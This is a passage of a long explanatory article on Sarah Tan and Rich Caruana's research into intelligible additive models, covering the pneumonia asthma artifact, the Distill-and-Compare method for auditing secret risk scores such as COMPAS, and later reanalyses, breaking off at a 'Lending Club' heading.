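# Sarah Tan and Rich Caruana's work on intelligible machine-learning models

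## The collaboration, and the pneumonia model it started from

Sarah Tan, a statistician, and Rich Caruana, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, study machine-learning models that a person can read. A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past records to predict something about new cases, such as whether a patient will die or a borrower will default. Many accurate models are black boxes, meaning that their workings are secret or too complex for a person to follow. Tan and Caruana work with generalized additive models (GAMs), which learn a separate curve for each feature (a recorded fact such as age or blood pressure) and add up the curves' values to make a prediction. Anyone can plot the curves, see what the model learned from the data, and change a curve that looks wrong. Caruana's group first used these models to predict medical risk. He and Tan also used them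 to audit other people's risk scores, whose workings outsiders could not inspect.

Tan came to the subject through public policy. She worked for New York City's health department and its public hospital system, and the *Older Publications and Posters* page of her website lists studies of hospital readmission from 2012 and 2013. She took her PhD in statistics at Cornell University, where Giles Hooker and Martin Wells advised her and Caruana sat on her thesis committee. She spent summers working with him at Microsoft Research, and her website's *Older News* page says she received a Microsoft Research grant for her dissertation in June 2018. After the PhD she joined Facebook's Core Data Science group and later moved to its Responsible AI team. Her Salesforce staff profile, *Sarah Tan*, lists her current post as Director of Responsible AI.

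The joint work builds on *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), which Caruana wrote with Yin Lou, Johannes Gehrke, Paul Koch, Marc Sturm and Noémie Elhadad, without Tan. Tan's name appears in August 2017, when the title slide of a keynote by Caruana (2017), *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, listed her and Lou first among his collaborators. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), by Tan, Caruana and colleagues, came out that October and was the first joint paper. Tan worked on it as a Microsoft Research intern.

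Tan is also first author of *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018). Other people led the remaining papers. Xuezhou Zhang led *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018). Benjamin Lengerich and Chun-Hao Chang each led a paper on how far to trust the graphs, and Lengerich Lab's *Intelligible ML* page lists both. Zhi Chen led two papers on faults in data, the later of which is *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023), written with Tan and colleagues. Both of Chen's papers use the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the current open-source version of the 2015 model.

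| First public | Title | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *Distill-and-Compare* | How can an outsider audit a risk score without access to the model? |
| 2018 | *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* | How well can a sum of curves explain a black-box model? |
| 2018 | *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* | How should the graphs look when there are more than two possible outcomes? |
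| 2019 | *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* | How should a model divide an effect between single features and pairs? |
| 2020 | *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* | Do different fitting methods give different graphs, and which deserve trust? |
| 2021 | *Using Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) to Detect Common Flaws in Data* | Which errors in a dataset become visible in the graphs? |
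| 2023 | *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* | What can the graphs reveal about values that nobody recorded? |

### How the model works

A GAM has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is the curve for that feature; its plot is the feature graph. $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no event is its probability $p$. The link function $g$ converts that probability to a scale on which effects can be added. For yes-or-no events, this scale is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where 0 means an even chance and negative numbers mean the event is less likely than not. $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Logistic regression, a standard tool of medical statistics, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

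Some effects do not add. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used, cancer patients are at highest risk when young, while among patients without cancer risk climbs with age. No age curve plus cancer curve can reproduce that pattern. The GA2M therefore adds terms for selected pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A single-feature curve is a main effect and a pair term is an interaction. A pair term plots as a heat map, so a person can still look at it. (Tan and colleagues call this model class iGAM.)

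The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed GAMs in the 1980s, and analysts usually fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth by construction. Caruana's group replaced the splines with very small decision trees. On the pneumonia data, the splines missed detail, and a spline GAM's accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression than to that of the GA2M. Caruana sketched the training procedure on the last slide of the keynote.

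1. Fit the one-feature curves by boosting. The algorithm takes one feature, fits a small tree to the error that the model still makes, adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve, and moves to the next feature. It goes round all the features many times. In the EBM, as Nori, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *InterpretML* (2019), each step is very small so that the order of the features does not matter.
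2. Freeze those curves. The error that remains, the residuals, should now contain only interactions and noise.
3. Rank every possible pair of features by how much of the residuals it could explain. With 46 features there are 1,035 pairs.
4. Fit terms for the best pairs. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate number of pairs on data left out of the fitting, decides how many to keep. The pneumonia model kept 10.
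5. Centre every graph so that its average over the training data is zero, and move the difference into the baseline.
6. Repeat the process on 10 to 100 random resamples of the data and average the results. The spread between repeats supplies rough error bars.

The order of steps 1 to 4 puts as much as possible into the single-feature curves, although other divisions between curves and heat maps can produce the same predictions. Editing depends on step 5 because an expert can delete a centred graph without shifting the model's average score.

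### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s Caruana worked on a project, spread over several institutions, to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The team tried many methods, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

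A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recounts that the doctors the team asked thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek care early, and doctors often send them straight to intensive care because they consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. The treatment works so well that asthmatics die less often than other patients. The records therefore show asthmatics' risk under aggressive treatment, but the team needed to estimate risk before anyone had decided on treatment. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatics home.

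The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected this in several ways, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might have learned other misleading patterns. For example, pregnant women might also have received quicker care and so appeared to be at low risk, and nobody could inspect the network to check. The team therefore went forward only with models they could understand, even though these were less accurate.

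### The 2015 pneumonia study

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the old datasets, which covers 14,199 patients with 46 features each. Of these patients, 10.86% died. The GA2M reached an AUC of 0.857 on held-out patients, compared with 0.854 for the GAM without pairwise interactions, 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression.

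These gaps are small, and the comparison doesn't include a neural network. On this dataset the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them level with the GA2M or slightly ahead. Most of the GA2M's gain over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of its curves. The logistic regression used age bands and similar intervals that medical experts had set by hand, and when the GA2M had to use the same intervals, its AUC fell by about 0.01. So the study gives little reason to think the GA2M predicts better than a good black-box model, but it does show that a readable model need not predict worse, an option the 1990s team didn't have.

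The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, which the 1990s rules had missed, probably because these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. This supported the earlier worry that the data contained other misleading patterns. Caruana believes the neural network had learned these patterns too, but nobody could read it to check.

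An expert has two ways to repair the asthma term. One is to set the whole graph to zero. The other is to redraw it so that asthma raises risk. Neither requires retraining. An invented patient shows the arithmetic. Suppose everything except asthma adds up to log-odds of −2.1, close to the average in the pneumonia data. Then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{2.1}} = 10.9\%$$

Suppose the patient has asthma and the asthma term is −0.3. The total falls to −2.4 and the predicted risk to 8.3%. Setting the term to zero brings the predicted risk back to 10.9%. Changing it to +0.3 raises the total to −1.8 and the risk to 14.2%.

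Setting the asthma term to zero is the cautious edit, but it treats asthmatics like any other patients with the same readings, and the doctors on the project thought asthmatics were at higher risk. Doctors must judge how far above zero to set the term, because almost no asthmatics in the data went without good care. Testing on held-out patients cannot determine the right value either, because they received the same aggressive treatment, and a corrected model may well score slightly worse on them.

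Heart rate needed a different repair. The graph showed high risk at very low and very high rates, with an oddly flat stretch between. Caruana and colleagues traced the flat stretch to the way heart rates were recorded. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was zero, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate in the normal range. The researchers left open what the model should predict there. Chen and colleagues, including Tan and Caruana, returned to the problem in 2023. Their EBM added 0.22 to the log-odds of death for heart rates between 38 and 125, but subtracted 0.04 for a recorded zero. It would therefore have put a patient's odds of death about 30% higher with a healthy pulse of 80 than with a zero. This is harmless while hospitals enter zero for "normal", but becomes dangerous once a hospital starts recording true values.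 Chen and colleagues redrew the stretch as a flat line at roughly the level for zero. They expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make much the same error on these data, without a graph that would reveal it.

### Keeping the suspect features

In the keynote, Caruana argued for keeping the asthma column rather than deleting it and retraining. His slide reads "Must keep potentially offending features in model!" Without the column, the analyst can no longer see the problem. The problem also gets harder to fix, because other features are correlated with asthma (chronic lung disease and wheezing are both among the 46) and the model can rebuild part of the pattern from them. Keeping the column concentrates most of the effect in one graph, where an expert can remove it after training. Caruana applied the same rule to race and gender.

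To decide whether to keep the asthma effect, someone has to inspect the model and know what it is for. An insurer setting aside money for future care wants to keep it, because asthmatics do survive more often under existing treatment, but a hospital deciding whom to admit has to remove it.

In the 2015 paper's other study, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 features. The GA2M's AUC was 0.783, against 0.784 for boosted trees and 0.752 for logistic regression. The model has more than 4,000 terms, which is too many graphs for anyone to read, so they sorted the terms for one patient at a time by how much each added to that patient's risk. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had been in hospital 19 times in the past year. Sorting explains individual predictions well but is less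 useful for finding hidden faults, because a term that lowers predicted risk, as asthma did in the pneumonia model, would be far from the top of the list.

Caruana described further limits in the keynote. The models are not causal, so a curve shows an association in the data and the user has to work out the reason for it. Correlated features are still a problem, and the graphs are only as easy to understand as the features they plot. The method works best on features that people have designed, and does not work as well as deep networks on raw signals such as pixels or speech.

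### Accuracy in 2026

An intelligible model is much easier to justify when it is as accurate as less intelligible ones. InterpretML, the project that maintains the EBM, describes it as about as accurate as random forests and boosted trees, and the project's own table of results on five datasets supports this. Independent tests have had more mixed results.

The most favourable results come from Krishnamoorthy (2026), who was testing a rival method in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*. On 24 real-world datasets, the EBM's mean AUC was 0.908, equal to XGBoost's and just below LightGBM's 0.909. Both are widely used versions of boosted trees. The EBM outperformed both on 16 synthetic datasets, but most of these were built around interactions between pairs of features, which suits a model made of pair terms. Krishnamoorthy also argues that ranking pairs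 on residuals can overlook features that matter only jointly, but the results hardly support this. With two such pairs hidden among 100 features, the EBM scored 0.956, the new method 0.960 and XGBoost 0.881.

The EBM does less well on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. The benchmark rates methods by Elo, the chess system, in which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first edition, in which the EBM at its best settings scored 1,292 and LightGBM 1,532. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints the standings of 31 October 2026, in which the EBM scored 1,254, placing 58th among 99 entries, and LightGBM scored 1,410. On those ratings, LightGBM would win on about seven datasets in ten. With default settings, the two are level. The figures for best settings come from blends of several models; a single tuned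 EBM, the kind an expert could read and edit, scores 1,220.

The leaders in 2026 are tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, that can predict on a new dataset without further training. The best of them, Kumo-Tabular, has an Elo score of 1,957 and would beat the EBM on about 98 datasets in 100. Because Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, the benchmark also reports how much of a method's error the best entry on each dataset would remove. The average is 20.6% for the EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM, 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular and 33.8% for linear models. By this measure, choosing an EBM over boosted trees still sacrifices little accuracy, but choosing it over a foundation model now sacrifices considerably more. A hospital would have to weigh that loss against the chance of finding another problem like the asthma term.

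## How to audit a risk score without access to the model

An expert can repair the pneumonia model because the hospital owns it and can inspect it. People scored by a court, a lender or a police force usually can't inspect the model that scored them. Its maker keeps the formula and training data secret, and outsiders can't test the model on made-up cases. Most earlier audits needed such access because the auditor removed or scrambled one feature, such as race, and then queried or retrained the model to see how its predictions changed. The auditor also had to decide beforehand which feature to suspect.

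Distill-and-Compare, which Tan, Caruana, Giles Hooker and Yin Lou published in 2018, needs only a table of past cases. This table, called the audit data, records each person's score, what happened afterwards, and some or all of the features used to calculate the score. The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain such a table from a Florida county for COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The auditor trains one GA2M to predict the score and another to predict the real outcome, then compares the two models' graphs feature by feature.

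### Putting the score on the right scale

One model predicts the COMPAS score, which runs from 1 to 10, and the other predicts the outcome, which is yes or no. For an outcome like that, a GA2M adds up effects in log-odds. Subtracting one model's graph from the other's makes sense only if each one-point step in the score corresponds to the same change in log-odds.

To check this, the auditor groups people by score, works out how often the event happened in each group, converts that share to log-odds and plots it against the score. For COMPAS, the points lie close to a straight line. For a Chicago police score that runs up to 500, risk is nearly flat below 350 and then rises sharply. The score's makers may have stretched the part of the scale that mattered to them, or the audit data may cover a different population from the training data. Either way, a mimic of the raw score would mislead.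 A feature that moved people from 100 to 300 would look important in the mimic's graph, even though people at those two scores faced almost the same risk.

The repair fits a monotonic spline, a smooth curve that never falls, from score to log-odds and replaces each score with the curve's value. This keeps everyone in the same order. It also assumes that the score is right on average at every level, and uses the real outcomes to adjust the score to fit that assumption. If a score overstated the risk of everyone in its top band, the repair would remove this error before the audit began. The audit can still find that the score is too harsh on some kinds of people and too lenient on others, because those errors can cancel out in the average.

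A mimic also predicts a narrower range than the scores it learned from, because its features never explain them completely. In an earlier version of the paper, *Auditing Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation With Side Information* (February 2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues therefore multiplied one model's predictions by a constant so that both models' predictions had the same standard deviation. In a still earlier version, *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, they instead divided each graph by its own standard deviation. But for a feature with only two values, the standardised graph shows the same two numbers however large the effect is, so the comparison can reveal only a reversed sign. Rescaling whole models keeps the relative sizes of the effects, though it would hide a score that reacted too weakly to everything.

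### Training the two models

Training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher) is known as distillation. Caruana co-wrote one of the papers that introduced the idea, in 2006, as a way to replace a large model with a small, fast one. In an audit the secret score is the teacher, and its student is the mimic model. Training minimises the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(m_t-r_t)^2$$

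where $T$ is the number of records, $r_t$ is the score of record $t$ after any repair, and $m_t$ is the mimic's prediction from that record's features, $x_t$.

The outcome model has no teacher. It learns from what happened, with $O(x_t)=1$ if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and minimises

$$L(O,\hat O)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[O(x_t)\log p_t+(1-O(x_t))\log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

where $p_t$ is the model's predicted probability of the event. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened, and it grows without limit for confident mistakes. (The published paper prints this formula without the minus sign, evidently a slip, since minimising that version would favour the worst predictions.)

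Both models must belong to the same class and use the same features and records. Otherwise the graphs could differ for reasons unrelated to the score. For instance, adding a feature to only the outcome model would change its curves for every feature correlated with the new one. Tan and colleagues hope that two models that differ only in their labels will "make similar mistakes", which cancel when one model's graphs are subtracted from the other's. The mistakes may not fully cancel, because the two labels contain different amounts of noise.

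The auditor includes race and sex as inputs to the mimic model even when the score's maker says the score ignores them. A flat graph for race in the mimic suggests that the score does not vary with race among people who are alike on the other recorded features. It doesn't prove equal treatment, since race can still affect the score through correlated features such as income.

### Subtracting the graphs

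Write $s_j(x_j)$ for what feature $j$ adds to the mimic's prediction and $o_j(x_j)$ for what it adds to the outcome model's. With both predictions in log-odds, and leaving out the terms for pairs, the gap between them for any person is

$$(s_0-o_0)+\sum_j\left[s_j(x_j)-o_j(x_j)\right]$$

The gap between the two models' predictions is exactly the difference in their baselines plus one difference for each feature. Each pair term also adds a difference, found by subtracting one model's heat map from the other's.

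An auditor can't subtract one decision tree's treatment of age from another's, because a tree sorts people by a chain of questions and has no separate part for age. One tree might ask about prior convictions first, and about age only for people who have several, while another might start with age. A slightly different sample can also change a tree's first question, and Tan and colleagues rejected trees because an auditor could mistake that instability for bias. An auditor can subtract linear models feature by feature, but they have only one slope for each numerical feature. On the COMPAS data, the slopes for age showed no difference where the curves did.

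### How certain is a difference?

Some gap between two fitted curves is inevitable, so the auditor needs a margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the difference at one value of a feature is

$$s-o\pm1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(o)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,o)}$$

The calculation includes the covariance because both models are trained on data from the same people. If an unusual batch of records raises both curves, the difference between them hardly changes.

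In an invented example, the mimic's graph has a value of $s=-0.20$ at age 19, and the outcome model's graph has a value of $o=0.30$. Each value has a variance of 0.01, and their covariance is 0.002. The difference $s-o$ is −0.50, and its variance is $0.01+0.01-0.004=0.016$. The margin is $1.96\times\sqrt{0.016}\approx0.25$, which gives an interval from about −0.75 to −0.25. The interval excludes zero, so the score appears to understate 19-year-olds' risk relative to their outcomes. A gap of 0.50 in log-odds means the score puts their odds about 40% too low.

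Checking whether the two curves' separate intervals overlap is a cruder method. With the same variances, a difference of 0.30 would be significant even though the intervals overlapped. The intervals are also pointwise, meaning each covers one age rather than the whole curve. On a graph with fifty ages, a few intervals may exclude zero by chance, so a band meant to hold for the whole curve needs a multiplier larger than 1.96.

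The variances come from a resampling scheme called the bootstrap of little bags. The auditor sets aside a random 15% of the records for testing and splits the rest into a training set (70% of the total) and a validation set (15%), used to decide when to stop boosting. The auditor repeats this inner split $L$ times, trains both models each time and averages each model's curves over the $L$ splits. The auditor repeats the whole procedure $K$ times, drawing a new test set each time. The variance of a curve at a given point is the variance of its $K$ averages there, and the covariance between the two models' curves is computed from the same $K$ pairs of averages.

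The sizes of the splits suggest that this estimate may understate the true variability, although Tan and colleagues call it conservative, meaning too high, because noise from the inner splits remains in the averages. Two random samples that each contain 85% of the same records share most of their people, so their curves will differ much less than curves from two fresh sets of people. For a plain average, the variance between such samples is only 0.15/0.85, or 18%, of the true sampling variance, and noise from the inner splits raises this to 43% at most. (With half-samples the ratio would be 0.5/0.5, which gives the full sampling variance.) If GA2M curves behave roughly like averages, and the team applied the formula as printed, the intervals are at least a third too narrow. In the invented example, correcting an 18% estimate would widen the interval to between −1.09 and 0.09, which includes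 zero.

Hooker and other colleagues have since returned to the problem in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026; this is Kevin Tan, not Sarah). Their method averages the small trees in an EBM instead of adding them up. In large samples, each curve's errors then follow a normal distribution whose variance can be estimated from a single fit. In simulations with 1,000 records and 5 to 20 features, 95% intervals from 250 bootstrap refits of an ordinary EBM contained the true value only 29% to 51% of the time. The new intervals contained it about 95% of the time, but they were five to seven times as wide, and the predictions were less accurate. The percentages for the ordinary bootstrap don't carry over to the audits, which use the little-bags scheme, but they are another reason to distrust narrow error bars from refitting. The new method doesn't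 yet cover yes-or-no outcomes, so an auditor could not use it for the outcome model or for the difference.

### From "Detecting Bias" to "Auditing"

The *Detecting Bias* version tested the null hypothesis, labelled "no bias", that a feature contributes equally to the score and to the outcome. An interval for the difference that excluded zero counted as evidence of bias. Tan (2018) cites the paper under that title in *Interpretable Approaches to Detect Bias in Black-Box Models*, a summary of her doctoral research. A February 2018 revision changed "Detecting Bias" to "Auditing" in the title, and the published paper kept the new word and added the name Distill-and-Compare. The claims also became more cautious. The heading "COMPAS is biased for some age and race groups" became "COMPAS may be biased", and finally "COMPAS disagrees with ground-truth outcomes".

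The later wording is more accurate. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the recorded outcomes contain that bias, and a score that reproduced it perfectly would pass the "no bias" test. A difference can also have causes other than bias. The data may include too few people of a given age, or the makers may have kept the formula simple at extreme values. The score may also use information the auditor doesn't have, and Tan proposed a test for this case.

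### Testing for missing features

Suppose a score uses employment history, which the audit data lack. Two defendants look identical to the auditor, but one has a steady job. The score rates that defendant lower than the mimic predicts. If steady work reduces reoffending, that defendant is also less likely to reoffend than the outcome model predicts. Across thousands of people, the two models' errors tend to rise and fall together. The test measures this with three correlation coefficients, one for straight-line association and two based on ranks, each with a 95% interval. An interval that includes zero suggests no important feature is missing.

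The test can only detect features that the score uses and that also help to predict the outcome. If a score penalised people for something irrelevant to their risk, the mimic would fit poorly, but its errors would be unrelated to the outcome model's. The test would therefore miss that feature, even though an auditor would very much want to know about it.

A flaw that both models share can also produce the correlation, even when no feature is missing. Suppose that risk jumps for young men with many prior convictions, by more than any two of those features explain, and that the score includes this jump. A GA2M has no term for three features at once, so both models will underpredict for the same people. The design makes this more likely because it relies on the models making similar mistakes, which are supposed to cancel when the auditor subtracts the graphs but appear in this test as correlated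 errors. As a safeguard, the auditor can repeat the test with a random forest, which can represent such combinations, since the test doesn't require readable models. If the correlation remains, a shared misfit is a less likely explanation. Correlation caused by a badly recorded feature would also remain, but in that case the auditor really is missing information.

It also matters whether the errors are signed. The published definition refers to an unspecified error metric, which suggests sizes, while the February 2018 version refers to residuals, which can be positive or negative. Some people are hard for any model to predict, so both models will make large errors on them. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) warns that a test sensitive to such matching sizes will usually raise a false alarm even if both models are exactly right.

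Another approach requires no model fitting. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) asked whether emergency doctors use information that is absent from the recorded features. They paired patients with nearly identical records, randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs, and repeated this many times. If the real decisions match the outcomes better than almost all the swapped versions, the doctors must know something that the records don't contain. The test found such knowledge in decisions about patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, even though a standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, and an auditor could also use it on a secret score instead of human decisions. A shared misfit cannot distort the result, but the test needs close pairs, which become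 scarce as the number of features grows.

### Two checks against known answers

Tan and colleagues tried the method on two scores they already knew something about. One was a formula that academic researchers had proposed for New York's stop-and-frisk programme to estimate whether a person stopped by police was carrying a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point for sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The team used it to score 126,457 stops from 2012 and trained a mimic on all 40 available features. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other features a weight of zero.

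This was an easy test, as the February 2018 version acknowledges. The formula is a sum with no noise and no missing inputs, and a linear regression recovered it too. The missing-feature test correctly found no missing features, but the mimic made almost no errors, so there were hardly any errors to correlate.

The Chicago score was harder to audit because its formula was not public. It estimates a person's chance of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police released 16 features and said that the score used 8 of them. The team gave the mimic all 16, and it put weight on those 8 and none on the others, which include race and sex. The outcome model found some of the other 8 useful, so their flat graphs in the mimic didn't mean that they carried no information. This complicated the comparison, because using features that the score ignores changes the outcome model's curves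 for the features they share. Tan and colleagues therefore advise training the outcome model a second time, on only the features that the score uses.

The mimic was less successful at reproducing the Chicago score itself. The table gives each model's root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of its error in the units of the score.

| Model trained to mimic the Chicago score | RMSE, raw score (0 to 500) | RMSE, after the scale repair |
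|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 17.4 | 0.32 |
| GAM, single features only | 17.2 | 0.32 |
| GA2M, with pairs | 16.5 | 0.31 |
| Random forest | 14.0 | 0.29 |

The forest had the same 16 features, so its lead on the raw score, 14.0 against 17.2, cannot come from extra information. Some of the score's behaviour must depend on combinations of features that a sum of curves cannot express. Part of the lead comes from the bend in the scale, and correcting the bend shrinks the lead to about the size of the margins of error. The graphs are therefore good evidence of which features the Chicago score uses, but they give a less complete account of how it combines them.

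The Chicago data also give a rough idea of how much a shared misfit can disturb the missing-feature test. If the police description is complete, no feature is missing, yet the two rank correlations were slightly above zero, with intervals of 0.01 to 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.02. Misfit could explain correlations this small. The February 2018 version of the paper treated them as some evidence of missing features, while the published version reported the same numbers but treated them as little evidence.

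Both checks test only the mimic. To test the comparison, an auditor would need a score with a deliberate fault, such as a penalty for one age group that the outcomes don't justify, and would then check whether the fault appears in the difference between the graphs.

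## What the COMPAS audit found, and Tan's later audits

COMPAS is the best-known of the secret scores that Tan and colleagues audited. According to *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Tan co-wrote, ProPublica's records cover 7,214 people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida. Each record includes the defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and COMPAS score from 1 to 10, and whether police arrested the person again within two years.

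These records were already at the centre of a public dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS and trades as equivant. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, after adjustment for reoffending, criminal history, age and sex. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of racial bias. ProPublica had set out to study race, whereas Tan and colleagues drew a graph for every feature they had.

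### Where the score and the outcomes part

The mimic model and the outcome model have almost the same graph for prior offences. Tan and colleagues took this as a sign that the mimic was faithful and that differences elsewhere were meaningful. The age graphs also overlap between 20 and 70, but they separate above 70 and at 18 and 19, where the mimic shows low risk and the outcome model's risk appears to be at its highest. The mimic puts Black defendants at higher risk, and white defendants at lower risk, than the outcomes warrant. Sex has opposite effects in the two models, and the COMPAS score is too high for women and too low for men.

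The audit used fewer than 7,000 defendants, of whom about 200 (3%) were aged 18 to 20, 35 (0.5%) were over 70 and 1,300 (19%) were women. The gap above 70 is therefore weak evidence, even though the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap there, while the gap for women rests on far more people.

Tan and colleagues offered four possible explanations for the differences and didn't choose between them. Some groups may be too small in the audit data or in the data behind COMPAS. COMPAS's makers may have kept the formula simple at extreme ages, where outcomes vary a lot. COMPAS may lack terms for pairs of features. When the team added such terms to their own models, being very young interacted strongly with sex, the seriousness of the charge and length of stay. A formula without pair terms can lower the predicted risk for some 18-year-olds only by lowering it for all 18-year-olds. Finally,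 COMPAS may use features that are missing from the audit data and that interact with the recorded ones.

Tan and colleagues warned that the outcomes may be biased too. The recorded outcomes are arrests, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote in a research summary that criminal-justice data emerge from "noisy measurements, individual judgements, and location-dependent context". If arrests overstate Black defendants' risk, the score is further from their actual conduct than the audit shows.

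### Why the COMPAS audit is weak

None of the team's models reproduced COMPAS well. On the 10-point scale, the RMSE was 2.00 for the GA2M, 2.02 for a random forest and 2.11 for a linear model. If all ten scores were equally common, predicting the average for everyone would give an RMSE of 2.87, so the GA2M accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores.

More records of the same kind would hardly improve the mimic model's predictions of the COMPAS score. ProPublica's data include another 3,000 people with a score but no outcome, and training a mimic doesn't require outcomes. Adding these people lowered the RMSE from 2.0 to 1.98, while training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

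Missing features are more likely to be the problem. The errors of the mimic and outcome models had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, compared with 0.00 to 0.01 for the Chicago police score, whose inputs the police had listed. Such a correlation could also arise if both models fit the data poorly in the same way, but the random forest did no better than the GA2M, so there is little sign of that.

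### A second analysis of the same records

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, worked out which features were missing from the public records. According to the makers' guide for practitioners, the score combines age, age at first arrest and several subscales built from a questionnaire. The records contained all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. Rudin and colleagues think Tan's team probably chose the right form of model, but they call the analysis "not valid" because of these gaps. If age is correlated with the missing answers, the mimic's age graph includes their effect.

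They tried to get around the gaps by looking at the lowest scores. According to the guide, only the two age terms can lower a score, so a person arrested for the first time, with no criminal history, should have about the lowest score possible at their age. On a plot of raw scores against age, the bottom edge of the points should therefore trace the age term alone. In the preprint of the same title, Rudin and colleagues (2018) fitted this edge for the general reoffending score, using 100 people. The edge falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50 and 0.021 a year after that, so an 18-year-old starts 0.39 points above a 25-year-old.

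Both teams found that age matters a great deal and that its effect is curved, but they disagree about the youngest defendants. The edge is highest at 18, without the dip that appears in the mimic's graph. The missing answers could explain this difference. For example, if 18-year-olds report less drug use than people a few years older, their scores will be lower, and the difference will appear as an effect of age in the mimic's graph. 18-year-olds would then really receive lower scores, but not because of the formula's age term. The edge may also be wrong, because it assumes that some people of nearly every age have the lowest possible value on every subscale, and nobody outside the company can check this for work, education or drugs.

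To test for an effect of race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Including race lowered the error of boosted trees from 0.520 to 0.506 and helped three other methods slightly. They concluded that, given age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race. But an effect can matter to a defendant even if it improves accuracy only slightly. If the sample were split into two equal groups and race were unrelated to the other inputs, a gain of this size would correspond to a gap of about 0.24 raw points between the groups, as much as four years of age changes a young adult's score. The result is therefore compatible with the modest race effect that an additive mimic might pick up. It doesn't settle whether the score is too high for Black defendants relative to their outcomes, which is the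 comparison Tan's team had made.

The two teams also disagree about criminal history. Tan and colleagues found that prior offences had much the same effect on the score as on the outcomes, whereas Rudin and colleagues found surprisingly little connection between criminal history and the score once they had removed the age curve. Rudin's team listed people who had the lowest violence score despite long records of violent charges, and suspected data-entry errors.

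Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote a reply from Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS. They called the guide's equation a "clearly informal description" that left out "appropriate variable transformations". This suggests that age does enter the formula as a curve, as both teams had found. Jackson and Mendoza also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link with criminal history, so at least part of the mismatch probably came from their data.

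COMPAS's maker, equivant, also objects to the common claim that the tool uses 137 inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of these items assess defendants' needs and play no part in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26. Even with the shorter list, the audit still lacks inputs that COMPAS uses, because the public records contain none of the 12 items on work and education, which count towards both the violence score and the general one.

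### Lending Club

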